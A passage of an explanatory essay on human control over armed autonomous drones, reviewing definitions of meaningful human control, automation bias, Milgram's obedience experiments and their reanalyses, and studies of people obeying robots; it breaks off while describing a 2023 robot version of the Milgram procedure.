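# Human oversight of lethal autonomous drones: what research on obedience and human factors suggests

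## What a drone operator decides and what the machine decides

An armed drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries a missile, a bomb or a built-in explosive charge. People fly some armed drones by remote control. On others, software finds objects on the ground and proposes them as targets. A third kind can pick and attack a target without anyone's approval, and governments have debated this kind at the United Nations for more than a decade. The political theorist Elke Schwarz reports in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that governments agree on little except that a person should keep a meaningful or appropriate level of control, however much the machine can do alone.

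In practice, the operator usually sits at a screen and has to approve an attack, monitor it or stop it. Two fields of research bear on whether the operator can do so. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied why people carry out orders they believe are wrong. Human-factors researchers study how people perform when they work with machines, such as pilots with autopilots or air-defence crews with radar software. Neither field began with drones, so applying their findings to drone operators takes some care.

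### One attack, step by step

In a hypothetical attack, a drone flies over a road looking for a truck that carries a rocket launcher. The attack has six steps: search (cameras sweep the area), detection (a vehicle stands out on the image), identification (the truck is judged to be carrying a launcher rather than pipes), selection (this truck is chosen as the target), approval (someone with authority permits the strike) and release (the weapon leaves the aircraft). The attack can be aborted at any point before release, and with some weapons afterwards. Which steps the operator performs and which the machine performs depends on the kind of drone.

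| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with a decision support system | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The crew steers aircraft and camera | The crew steers; software scans the video | The drone patrols an area that a person set beforehand |
| Detection | The crew spots the truck | Software marks the truck | Software |
| Identification | Crew and analysts judge what it is | Software proposes a label; the operator accepts or rejects it | Software compares the truck with a stored target type |
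| Selection | Crew, commander or ground controller | Software may rank candidates; a person picks one | Software |
| Approval | Commander or crew | Commander or operator, partly on the software's output | None for the single target; a person approved the mission |
| Release | Operator | Operator | Software |
| Abort | Operator | Operator, if he or she notices the error | A supervisor, if there is one and the radio link holds |

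In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) described the drones of their day as having little automation, with a person in control of any use of weapons at all times. Even so, one person rarely decides everything. With or without automation, the person who fires the weapon may not be the one who chose the target. In a planned air strike on a fixed target, they explain, lawyers, staff and commanders choose the target in advance and the pilot carries out the mission. When a threat appears suddenly, the pilot may have to decide quickly and alone. When aircraft support troops, a controller on the ground may hold the main responsibility.

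The middle of the sequence changes when the operator uses a decision support system, software that recommends an identification or an action for a person to accept or reject. Schwarz describes two American programmes. Project Maven, which began in 2017, applies machine learning to drone video to identify and track potential targets. ATLAS, for ground vehicles, gives its operator a list of "objects of interest" and leaves the operator to judge whether they are hostile. In both, the operator still releases the weapon but chooses from what the software has listed, and may never look again at a truck the software left out.

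The third column begins at the point where the machine selects the targets. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may also acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in. An operator may select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but not every tank of a certain model. So a missile that homes in on the truck the operator chose is semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to hit any truck of that type is autonomous.

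This distinction is useful, but it is drawn late in the sequence. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. That puts the first two columns of the table in the same legal class, although the crew finds its own target in one and clicks on a suggested target in the other.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system can attack without authorisation, but a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody can intervene. Remotely piloted drones and drones with decision support have a human in the loop. Autonomous drones have a human on the loop or out of it. The US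 definition covers both, so a drone still counts as autonomous when a supervisor can stop it.

Officials do not use these terms consistently. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 directive, the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Yet a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same Bloomberg report, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, covers an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision describes human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which put a human on the loop, as a future development. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't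 Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The main problem with the labels is that they describe a person's place in the process rather than the person's ability to control it, and better definitions would not fix this. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the problem with a case from the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person is in the loop, since no shot is fired without a human act, but controls nothing important because he or she doesn't know what the light means or what the weapon will hit.

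Horowitz and Scharre compare a person who presses a button in response to a signal with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot knows about the aircraft only through sensors and computers. They still count this as control because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge about the weapon, the likely targets and the situation, and then judges whether to shoot. The two cases look nearly the same from outside, since each person receives a signal and presses a button. They differ in the information the person has and the judgment he or she makes, neither of which is covered by the phrase "in the loop".

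"On the loop" is just as loose a term. By 2015, at least 30 countries had supervised defensive weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets faster than a crew could approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre regard these as under human control because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on and can switch it off. Schwarz, however, doubts that anyone can exercise control, moral or otherwise, in the seconds that Phalanx, a ship's gun of this kind, takes to complete an engagement. Both have a point. An officer who activates the gun on an empty sea has already made the important judgment, but the supervisor of a drone that hunts for trucks along a busy road has not, because the facts that matter emerge later.

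### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe a requirement that labels such as "human in the loop" don't cover. It means that people must have enough information, time, understanding and power to determine a use of force and to answer for it. Its exact meaning is still disputed, and the US Department of Defense instead refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three accounts have done the most to define meaningful human control.

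Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) for delegates to the UN talks. The paper starts from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable, and that a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without clear awareness, does not provide the control needed. It then names four elements of meaningful human control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. There must be timely human action and a chance to intervene in time. Someone must be accountable.

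Roff and Moyes's most demanding claim is that humans must control each individual attack at the tactical level, because the law of war obliges the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions each time. A general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough, and a drone that has destroyed one truck may not begin a second attack without a new human order. They acknowledge that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends, how far apart its targets may lie or how long it may last. A military can therefore weaken human judgment by defining an attack too broadly.

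Horowitz and Scharre base their account of human control on weapons that armies already use without controversy. It has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that people can control it. They reject stricter proposals, such as the 2014 call by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, for "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means to abort every attack quickly. They object that people who fired catapults never had such awareness, and that a rock can't be called back once thrown. This is a fair reply to a demand for perfection, but a standard drawn from existing practice inherits the faults of that practice. Roff and Moyes list as an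 open question how far, if at all, existing practice should guide the future.

The third account comes from philosophy and focuses less on the moment of firing. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the whole system, people and machines together, respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Their example is a method for telling whether children are present at a target. It tracks that fact only if it would report children whenever they were there and would not report them if they were absent. A method can give many correct answers without meeting this test. One image classifier was very good at telling wolves from huskies, but it relied on the snow in the background and would have misclassified a husky in snow. The system must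 also act on the reasons, so if a commander would call off the strike because of the children, the strike must stop.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold him or her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how a well-meaning organisation can fail to meet this condition. The programmers know the limits of the software but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but think the software is better than it is. When civilians die, nobody involved both understands the software and accepts responsibility for its effects.

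The accounts part company over whether a human must approve every attack. Roff and Moyes say yes; Horowitz and Scharre accept supervised defensive weapons in which nobody does; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow in principle for control at a distance in time and space, though they doubt that the machines of 2018 could meet their conditions on a battlefield. On what an operator needs when there is an operator, they overlap a good deal, and the overlap yields a test of five questions:

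- Information: does the operator have accurate facts about the target and its surroundings, including facts that the software did not supply?
- Time: is there enough of it to weigh those facts before release, or before an abort becomes impossible?
- Understanding: does the operator know what the system can do, and where it tends to fail?
- Power to refuse: can the operator say no, have the refusal take effect, and do so free of duress?
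- Responsibility: does an identifiable person know that he or she will answer for the result?

The man with the light bulb may have the power to refuse, but he lacks the information and understanding to judge whether he should. A drone operator with a clear picture and good training still lacks time if he has only four seconds to decide. Schwarz doubts that operators of AI-enabled weapons can meet all these conditions. She argues that even the software's makers cannot follow how it works, that frequent updates keep operators from forming a stable mental picture of it, and that militaries buy it for its speed. Her case is largely conceptual, so we need experiments and accident records to learn how often real people fail and under which conditions.

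### When the operator trusts the machine

An operator can have all five and still use them poorly. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, the software labels the lorry a rocket launcher, and the operator approves the strike even though the pipes are visible on the video. In an error of omission, the person misses something the machine did not flag. For example, a family walks towards the lorry and no alert sounds, so the operator, who has come to wait for alerts, does not see the family. Schwarz, drawing on work by the engineer Mary Cummings, notes that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, especially when time is short.

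Operators can also make worse decisions by trusting the machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Suppose an operator saw the software mistake a tractor for a tank last week. Today it identifies the vehicle on the screen as an ambulance. The software is right about ambulances far more often than he is, but he remembers the tractor, overrules the correct warning and fires on the ambulance.

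Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches how reliable the system is in a given situation. An operator with calibrated trust readily accepts the software's labels over open desert at noon, where tests have shown it to be accurate, and checks each one over a town at dusk, where it often errs. This depends on the third question of the test, since operators cannot match their trust to a reliability they do not know.

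The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of an operator's control. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are correct. An operator who approves them all allows 10 wrongful attacks. A second operator, uneasy about the machine, refuses 20 at random, which on average stops 2 wrongful attacks and 18 correct ones. A third refuses exactly the 10 that are wrong. The second operator refuses twice as many targets as the third but prevents only a fifth as many wrongful attacks.

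Some person has such a veto over almost every armed drone in the first two columns of the table, and a supervisor has one over many in the third. The remaining questions are whether people use the veto when the machine or the commander is wrong, and what makes them go ahead when they have seen a reason to stop.

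## Milgram's obedience experiments and what survives of them

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University to find out when people refuse an order to hurt someone. In each experiment, a researcher told a volunteer to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but Milgram hid this from the volunteers. Psychologists still argue about how to interpret the results, which are the best-known evidence on why people continue after seeing a reason to stop.

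Part of the argument is about what "obedience" means. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* lists four typical ingredients: a legitimate authority, a demand that the person considers immoral, an inner conflict over that demand, and a decision to comply anyway. A soldier who cleans his rifle on a sergeant's order complies, but he sees nothing wrong with the order and feels no conflict. Whether Milgram measured obedience in this sense therefore depends on what his volunteers thought they were doing.

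### The procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first experiment in the series. Milgram advertised in a newspaper and by post for people to take part in a study of memory and learning, and chose 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and nearby towns. They included postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each received $4.50, which the experimenter said he could keep whatever happened after he arrived.

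Each volunteer met two men who worked for Milgram. A biology teacher in a gray technician's coat played the experimenter, and a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant pretended to be another volunteer. The volunteer and the accountant drew slips from a hat to decide who would be "teacher" and who "learner". Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real volunteer always got that role. The experimenter then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist and told him that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

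The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels under the switches went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The experimenter gave every teacher a real 45-volt shock to make the machine convincing. The teacher then read out pairs of words and tested whether the learner remembered them. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to announce the voltage, press the switch and go one switch higher the next time. The learner followed a script and gave about three wrong answers for every right one.

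In this first version the teacher heard no protest until 300 volts, when the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. Milgram soon wrote a more disturbing script, which *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) calls the New Baseline. In it, the learner mentions a mild heart condition at the start, complains about his heart at 150 and 195 volts, refuses to cooperate at 300, screams at the shocks that follow, and falls silent after 345.

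If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter answered with up to four "prods" in a fixed order. He first said "Please continue", then "The experiment requires that you continue", then that it was "absolutely essential" to continue, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. Milgram scored each person by the highest shock he gave. Only those who pressed all 30 switches counted as obedient, so a man who gave 375 volts and then quit counted as defiant.

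Of the 40 men, 26 (65 percent) went to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men quit after that shock, four after the next, and the other five by 375 volts. Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict the result. On average they expected 1.2 percent to reach the end, and the highest prediction was 3 percent. In the version where the learner mentioned a heart condition, 26 of 40 participants again went to the end.

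Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered as they gave the shocks, 14 had fits of nervous laughter, and one had a seizure so violent that the experimenter stopped the session. When an interviewer later asked how painful the last shocks had been for the learner, the average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Several of the men who obeyed had voiced the same fears as the men who quit.

### How the result changed with the situation

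Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) used his handwritten data sheets to count how many people in each version gave the 450-volt shock. The table lists the versions most like the use of remote weapons, where the person who acts may be far from the victim, far from the commander, or responsible for only part of the attack. It also includes one group that received no order to raise the voltage.

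| Situation | People in the group | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room; teacher hears only pounding | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Learner in another room; teacher hears his voice | 40 | 25 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves the room and gives a telephone number | 40 | 9 (22.5%) |
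| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 40 | 15 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves an apparent fellow volunteer in charge of the shock level | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| An apparent fellow volunteer suggests the levels without any authority | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Teacher reads the words while someone else gives the shocks | 40 | 37 (92.5%) |
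| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |

Teachers obeyed more when the learner was far away and less when the experimenter was far away. The highest obedience rate in the table comes from people who just read out the questions while another apparent volunteer pressed the switches. Only 3 of these 40 people dropped out. Someone in this role can tell himself that he isn't hurting anyone and that the shocks would continue if he quit.

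Milgram's experiments show less clearly than many textbooks suggest that people ignore an authority without credentials. The textbooks usually cite the group in which a fellow volunteer merely suggested the shock levels and 4 out of 20 obeyed. But 11 out of 20 obeyed when the experimenter, before leaving, had put a fellow volunteer in charge and given him the power to set the levels. Haslam and colleagues think the missing instruction explains the low figure better than the missing white-coat status does.

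The version with two experimenters had two parts, and the pooled analysis counts only the second because the first ended at 150 volts. That is probably why Scientific American's *Culture of Shock* reports that nobody went to 450 volts when the authorities disagreed. On either count, one authority saying "stop" largely cancelled the effect of the other's order to continue.

To separate these influences, Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 people, and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of the situation multiplies the odds of reaching 450 volts when the other features stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 26 people out of 40 means odds of 26 to 14, or about 1.9. A feature with coefficient B multiplies the odds by e to the power of B. The odds rose about ninefold when the teacher merely assisted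 (B = 2.22). They fell to about a third when the experimenter was absent (B = −1.14), to a twelfth when peers refused (B = −2.49), and to a sixteenth when the teacher chose the shock level (B = −2.79).

These numbers are less exact than they look. Haslam and colleagues coded 14 features, but seven of them, including merely assisting and peers who refused, appear in only one version each. The regression cannot separate the effect of such a feature from anything else that was unusual about that group. The groups were also small. If 4 people out of 20 obeyed, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8 to 42 percent. When Milgram repeated the heart-condition version with two different actors, the number who obeyed fell from 26 to 20 out of 40, so a gap of that size between two other versions is weak evidence that the change between them mattered. For example, 19 out of 40 obeyed when he moved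 the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport. The pooled analysis found no reliable effect of the setting, although psychologists have often taken this result to mean that Yale's prestige mattered. The differences between 37, 26 and 4 out of 40 are far too large to dismiss in this way.

### Three explanations

Milgram's own explanation was the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as the instrument of someone else's will and therefore doesn't feel responsible for what he does. If this is right, obedience should fall when the authority leaves, when two authorities disagree, or when nobody gives an order, because the person then has nobody to pass the responsibility to. Obedience did fall in all three situations. If Milgram was right, people who obeyed should also say that the experimenter was responsible.

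The theory's weakness is that Milgram never measured the shift in responsibility separately from the obedience it was supposed to explain. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* adds that a theory based on the experimenter's status cannot account for the people who refused him in the same situation. It also describes how the researcher Emilie Caspar has revived Milgram's idea with new shock experiments and interviews with people who took part in the mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda. Many told her they were following orders, as the theory predicts, but they have a strong motive to say so even if it isn't true.

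The main rival explanation, engaged followership, holds that people continue because they identify with the authority's purpose. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not Nick Haslam, of the pooled analysis) have done most to develop it. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, summarises it as a willingness to do bad things that seem morally good because they serve a grander cause, in this case science. If so, obedience should depend on whether the teacher feels closer to the experimenter or to the learner. Reicher, Haslam and a colleague asked psychologists and students to judge this for 15 of Milgram's versions, and Milgram's participants obeyed more in the versions where the judges expected a closer bond with the experimenter. *New Insight on a Famous Study*, in The American Scholar, reports that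 many participants were proud to have taken part, which also fits this explanation.

But the judges' ratings don't show what the teachers themselves felt. A judge who reads that the experimenter has left the room may guess both that the teacher will feel less close to the experimenter and that the teacher will obey less. The pride teachers expressed afterwards doesn't show what they felt during the experiment either, because Milgram's staff had by then told them that they had contributed to science.

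A third explanation is gradual commitment. Each shock is only 15 volts stronger than the last, so someone who has just given 135 volts has little reason to object to 150. Refusing would also mean admitting that the earlier shocks were wrong. The theory predicts that people will stop mainly when something new happens, and that those who continue past that moment will usually go on to the end. In the first experiment, nobody quit until the learner pounded on the wall, and 9 of the 14 who quit did so immediately after one of the two shocks that made him pound. In the version where the learner protests at 150 volts, 33 of the 40 teachers continued past his protest, and 26 of those 33 went to 450. The Psychologist likens 150 volts to a point of no return.

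That phrase may claim too much. People inclined to obey are more likely to get past 150 volts, and they would be more likely to reach 450 even if the earlier shocks had no effect on them. Gradual commitment may explain why a person who has started finds it hard to stop, but it can't explain most of the variation in the table, because the switches were the same in every version while obedience ranged from 2.5 to 92.5 percent.

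### What the tapes show about the explanations

Milgram recorded most of his sessions, and researchers have used the tapes to test these ideas. Kaposi, in *Please continue*, examined 140 sessions and noted everything the experimenter did. The experimenter said "Please continue" far more often than all the other prods combined, and the teacher almost always went on. The experimenter hardly ever tried to inspire or bully people. When he argued, the teacher tended to leave at once.

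Kaposi considers this a problem for engaged followership, since the experimenter did not behave like a leader who wins people over to a cause. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experimenter was supposed to say "Please continue" first, when people were only a little hesitant. Those who heard his arguments had usually begun to resist already, and the polite phrase might have failed with them too. Teachers who already believed in the research when they arrived would also not have needed the experimenter to win them over.

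Kaposi and David Sumeghy have since published a second analysis, which Petrova (2026) describes in detail in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. They listened to 136 full sessions from four versions close to the standard one and checked whether the teacher followed the rules of the memory test. For every shock, he was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient teachers did all of this every time. On average, they left out or spoiled at least one step in 48.4 percent of the shock sequences, compared with 30.6 percent of completed sequences among teachers who later refused. The most common violation among the obedient teachers was reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it.

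If the teachers gave shocks because they cared about the science, those who continued should have followed the study's procedure more closely than those who quit, but they followed it less closely. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the memory study broke down while the experimenter failed to intervene, and that his silence was a kind of coercion.

This comparison calls for caution because teachers broke few rules early on and many more once the protests grew loud. The obedient went through all of the late shocks, while those who quit missed some or all of them, and this alone would give the obedient a higher average. Kaposi and Sumeghy also accept that they can't tell from the tapes whether people broke the rules out of stress, forgetfulness or a wish to drown out the screams. The study does establish that the teachers kept pressing the switch after they had stopped doing the task that was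 supposed to justify it. That is hard to explain if people continue because they believe in the purpose, and less so if they have simply got into a routine.

### Did the participants believe in the shocks?

The most serious objection to Milgram's work is that his volunteers may not have believed they were seriously hurting anyone. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that people would trust a university not to let anyone come to serious harm, whatever they heard through the wall. Some obedient participants said the same afterwards, including one who told the interviewer that the researchers would not cause themselves trouble by seriously injuring someone.

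Gina Perry and her colleagues found an analysis in Milgram's archive by his assistant Taketo Murata, who had compared how far people went with how firmly they believed that the learner was in pain. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed it gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. Perry told PsyPost that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter (*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, 2019). She also said that most of Milgram's participants were defiant, and that many refused in order to spare the learner pain.

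In the pooled data, 417 of 740 people stopped before 450 volts, but this majority depends on which situations Milgram happened to test. If he had run five more groups of assistants and fewer groups in which the teacher sat beside the learner, most people would have obeyed. For the same reason, we can infer little about people in general from the overall obedience rate of 43.6 percent.

Milgram replied to the doubters that 80.1 percent of participants later said they had fully or probably believed the shocks were real. The psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris defend him in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, published in Scientific American. They reanalysed his data and found that obedient and defiant participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would tremble and sweat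 over shocks they knew to be fake.

Some of the apparent disagreement between the two sides may come from where they draw the line between belief and doubt. Milgram's figure groups people who were certain the shocks were real with those who thought they probably were, while Murata separated people who were certain from everyone else. If doubt made people more willing to continue, the difference would show up in Murata's comparison but could disappear in Milgram's. Both sides also rely on what participants said afterward. Someone who went to 450 volts has good reason to remember never quite believing the shocks were real, so obedience may have produced some of the reported doubt, though it is impossible to tell from the archive how much.

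Russell offers a different answer, developed with Robert Gregory. In their view, it doesn't matter whether participants fully believed the shocks were real, as long as they weren't sure the shocks were fake. A teacher who suspected a trick couldn't see through the wall to check, so by continuing he risked another man's life on a guess. Some sceptics recognised this and stopped. One said afterwards that, "plant or not", he would not risk the learner getting hurt.

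This is a good reply to the claim that the experiments are worthless, but it changes what they demonstrate. Taking a risk because you trust an institution to have made things safe is a lesser wrong than knowingly torturing someone. It is also hard to judge without knowing how big the person thought the risk was. A teacher who thought there was a 1% chance that the shocks were real is in a different position from one who thought there was a 50% chance, but Milgram scored them the same way.

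### Departures from the script

Milgram wrote that the experimenter used four prods in order and then ended the session. Perry and Stephen Gibson found from the recordings that he often did not. According to Russell's summary of their findings, the experimenter repeated prods, changed their order, left some out, and used five others that Milgram never mentioned in print. In one session he left the room and pretended to ask the learner whether he was willing to go on. He kept to the rules fairly strictly at the beginning of the series but became more insistent later. Near the end, he told one woman 26 times to continue, despite her repeated refusals.

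Milgram's comparison of women with men, in which 26 out of 40 obeyed in each group, isn't fair because the women faced more pressure. Other comparisons between early and late groups have the same problem. It matters less for the groups in which the experimenter left the room, which also came late in the series, because obedience there was low even though extra pressure would have raised it.

Milgram also designed the experiment to produce a striking result. In a trial run in July 1961, the teachers could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly all of them went to the end. According to Russell, Milgram then added the pounding on the wall because he needed some people to refuse so that he could compare situations. The famous 65 percent therefore depended partly on how much protest he let the teacher hear. He also left out of his book a group of 20 people who each brought a friend or relative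 to act as the learner, of whom only 3 went to 450 volts.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) goes further and argues that Milgram assembled a bleak story about human nature, reported his results selectively and drew too much from them. Even this critique grants that the studies have merit as demonstrations of how much a situation can influence people, so the dispute is about how far one can generalise from them.

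### Replications

Ethics rules now prevent researchers in the United States from repeating the full experiment, but Jerry Burger repeated part of it, as he describes in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). In Milgram's version, 79 percent of the people who continued past the learner's first protest at 150 volts went to the end. Burger therefore ran the experiment with 70 adults and stopped everyone at 150 volts. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that 70 percent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's experiment, and that the difference was not statistically significant.

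If 79 percent of Burger's willing participants had gone on to 450 volts, they would have made up about 55 percent of the total. But this estimate applies a figure from 33 people in the 1960s to a different group more than four decades later. On the other hand, Burger made it easier to refuse. Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever* notes that he repeatedly reminded the 29 men and 41 women that they could stop at any time.

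Some of Burger's participants first watched another person refuse, but this did not change what they did. In Milgram's experiment, by contrast, two peers who refused brought obedience down to 10 percent. One dissenter may have less influence than two, or a dissenter's influence may take longer to work than Burger's shorter procedure allowed. Until someone tests these explanations, it would be unwise to count on a single objector to change a group's behaviour.

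In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and his colleagues also stop the experiment at 150 volts. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* reports that their 2015 study found even more obedience than Milgram did, but with weaker shocks. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point out that Milgram's "teacher" only tested the learner and did not teach. In the standard condition of the team's new experiment, 36 out of 40 people pressed all ten switches. The researchers expected fewer participants to do so if they had first taught the learner the material, and the results partly confirmed this.

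The Polish figure of 90 percent and Milgram's 65 percent measure different things, though they are often compared. Pressing the last of ten switches is much easier than pressing the last of thirty. Milgram's closest figure is the 82.5 percent who continued after 150 volts, having already heard the learner protest. The Polish studies show that people still follow an experimenter's orders to give shocks, but not how many would continue through the learner's screams and silence.

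Niemi and her co-authors count 20 replications around the world, some close to the original and others quite loose. In one, participants were told to make discouraging remarks to job applicants until the applicants failed a test and lost the chance of a job. This version is useful because it doesn't depend on participants believing that they are giving real electric shocks.

### Findings that hold under every reading

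A large share of the teachers in Milgram's experiments continued although they were free to leave, would lose no money and faced no punishment. Even if many of them thought the learner was probably safe, as sceptics argue, they could not check, and they kept going because a man they had just met told them to. Any who believed the shocks were real thought they were hurting a stranger and continued against their own judgment.

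The large differences between the situations survive too, although their causes are uncertain. Far fewer people went to the end when the learner was close, when others refused or when the authorities disagreed, and far more did when they only assisted. Bringing the learner into the room may have made the teacher feel sorry for him or believe he was real. Two peers who refused may have given the teacher the courage to follow them or alerted him to a danger he had played down. The evidence is strongest for the very large differences, and Burger's result leaves some doubt about how many peers must refuse to reduce obedience.

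Distress is a poor sign that someone will refuse. Many of Milgram's obedient participants trembled, complained and asked whether the learner was all right, and then pressed the next switch. They did so whether they were sure they were hurting the learner or only feared it. The experimenter usually answered their objections with "Please continue", and an objection has an effect only if the person stops or someone with authority acts on it.

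The share of Milgram's participants who continued to the end ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40, depending on who gave the order, how clearly they gave it, and what the participant had to do. There is therefore no fixed rate of obedience to carry over from Yale to a military unit. The authority was always a human being, so it remains an open question whether people would do the same for a robot or software.

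## When a robot or a commander gives the order

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) at the University of Manitoba gave the experimenter's job to a robot to test whether people would also obey a machine. They kept the outline of Milgram's procedure but replaced the electric shocks with a tedious task. Volunteers changed file extensions from .jpg to .png, one file after another, for up to 80 minutes.

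### A robot in charge of a boring task

Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The researchers told the volunteers that the files would help train machine-learning systems, and told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Anyone who tried to leave heard up to four prods, the last of which was "The experiment requires that you continue." A 27-year-old actor in a lab coat gave the prods to half of the volunteers. The other half heard them from a Nao, a harmless-looking robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice.

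With the actor in charge, 86 percent of participants stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 percent when the robot was in charge. Young and Cormier's article gives no group sizes, and 46 percent could mean as few as 6 people out of 13, so the true gap may be much smaller or larger.

The volunteers argued with the robot, offered it compromises and pointed out that they were free to go, and many then went back to renaming files. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken. They probably stayed for some reason other than trust in its judgment, such as not wanting to spoil the researchers' study.

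According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*, a hidden person controlled the robot from the next room and improvised some of its replies. The volunteers had heard that the team was helping the engineering department to test a robot with advanced artificial intelligence. Cormier and colleagues suggest that some volunteers may have seen a person, rather than the robot, as the authority. The researchers held the real authority in the sense that they chose the task, controlled what the robot said and decided when a session ended, but it is harder to tell whether the volunteers stayed because of them.

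Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, followed this up with experiments comparing a robot with a human experimenter, a remote-controlled robot and robots of other shapes. About half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and they suspect obedience depends more on how much authority people think the robot has. This fits the idea that people obey someone behind the machine, because participants were no more obedient to a robot that seemed to think for itself than to one that didn't. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

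In Poland, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance under human and humanoid robot supervision*, repeated and extended the earlier work. They found that 63 percent obeyed the robot and 75 percent obeyed the human, a gap of 12 percentage points compared with 40 in Manitoba. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, a kind of half-hearted obedience that can't be measured by counting who stayed to the end.

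### A robot in Milgram's procedure

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would hurt someone else on a robot's orders. The study used the shortened Polish version of Milgram's procedure, with ten switches and fake shocks. A professor gave the orders to 20 people, and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20.

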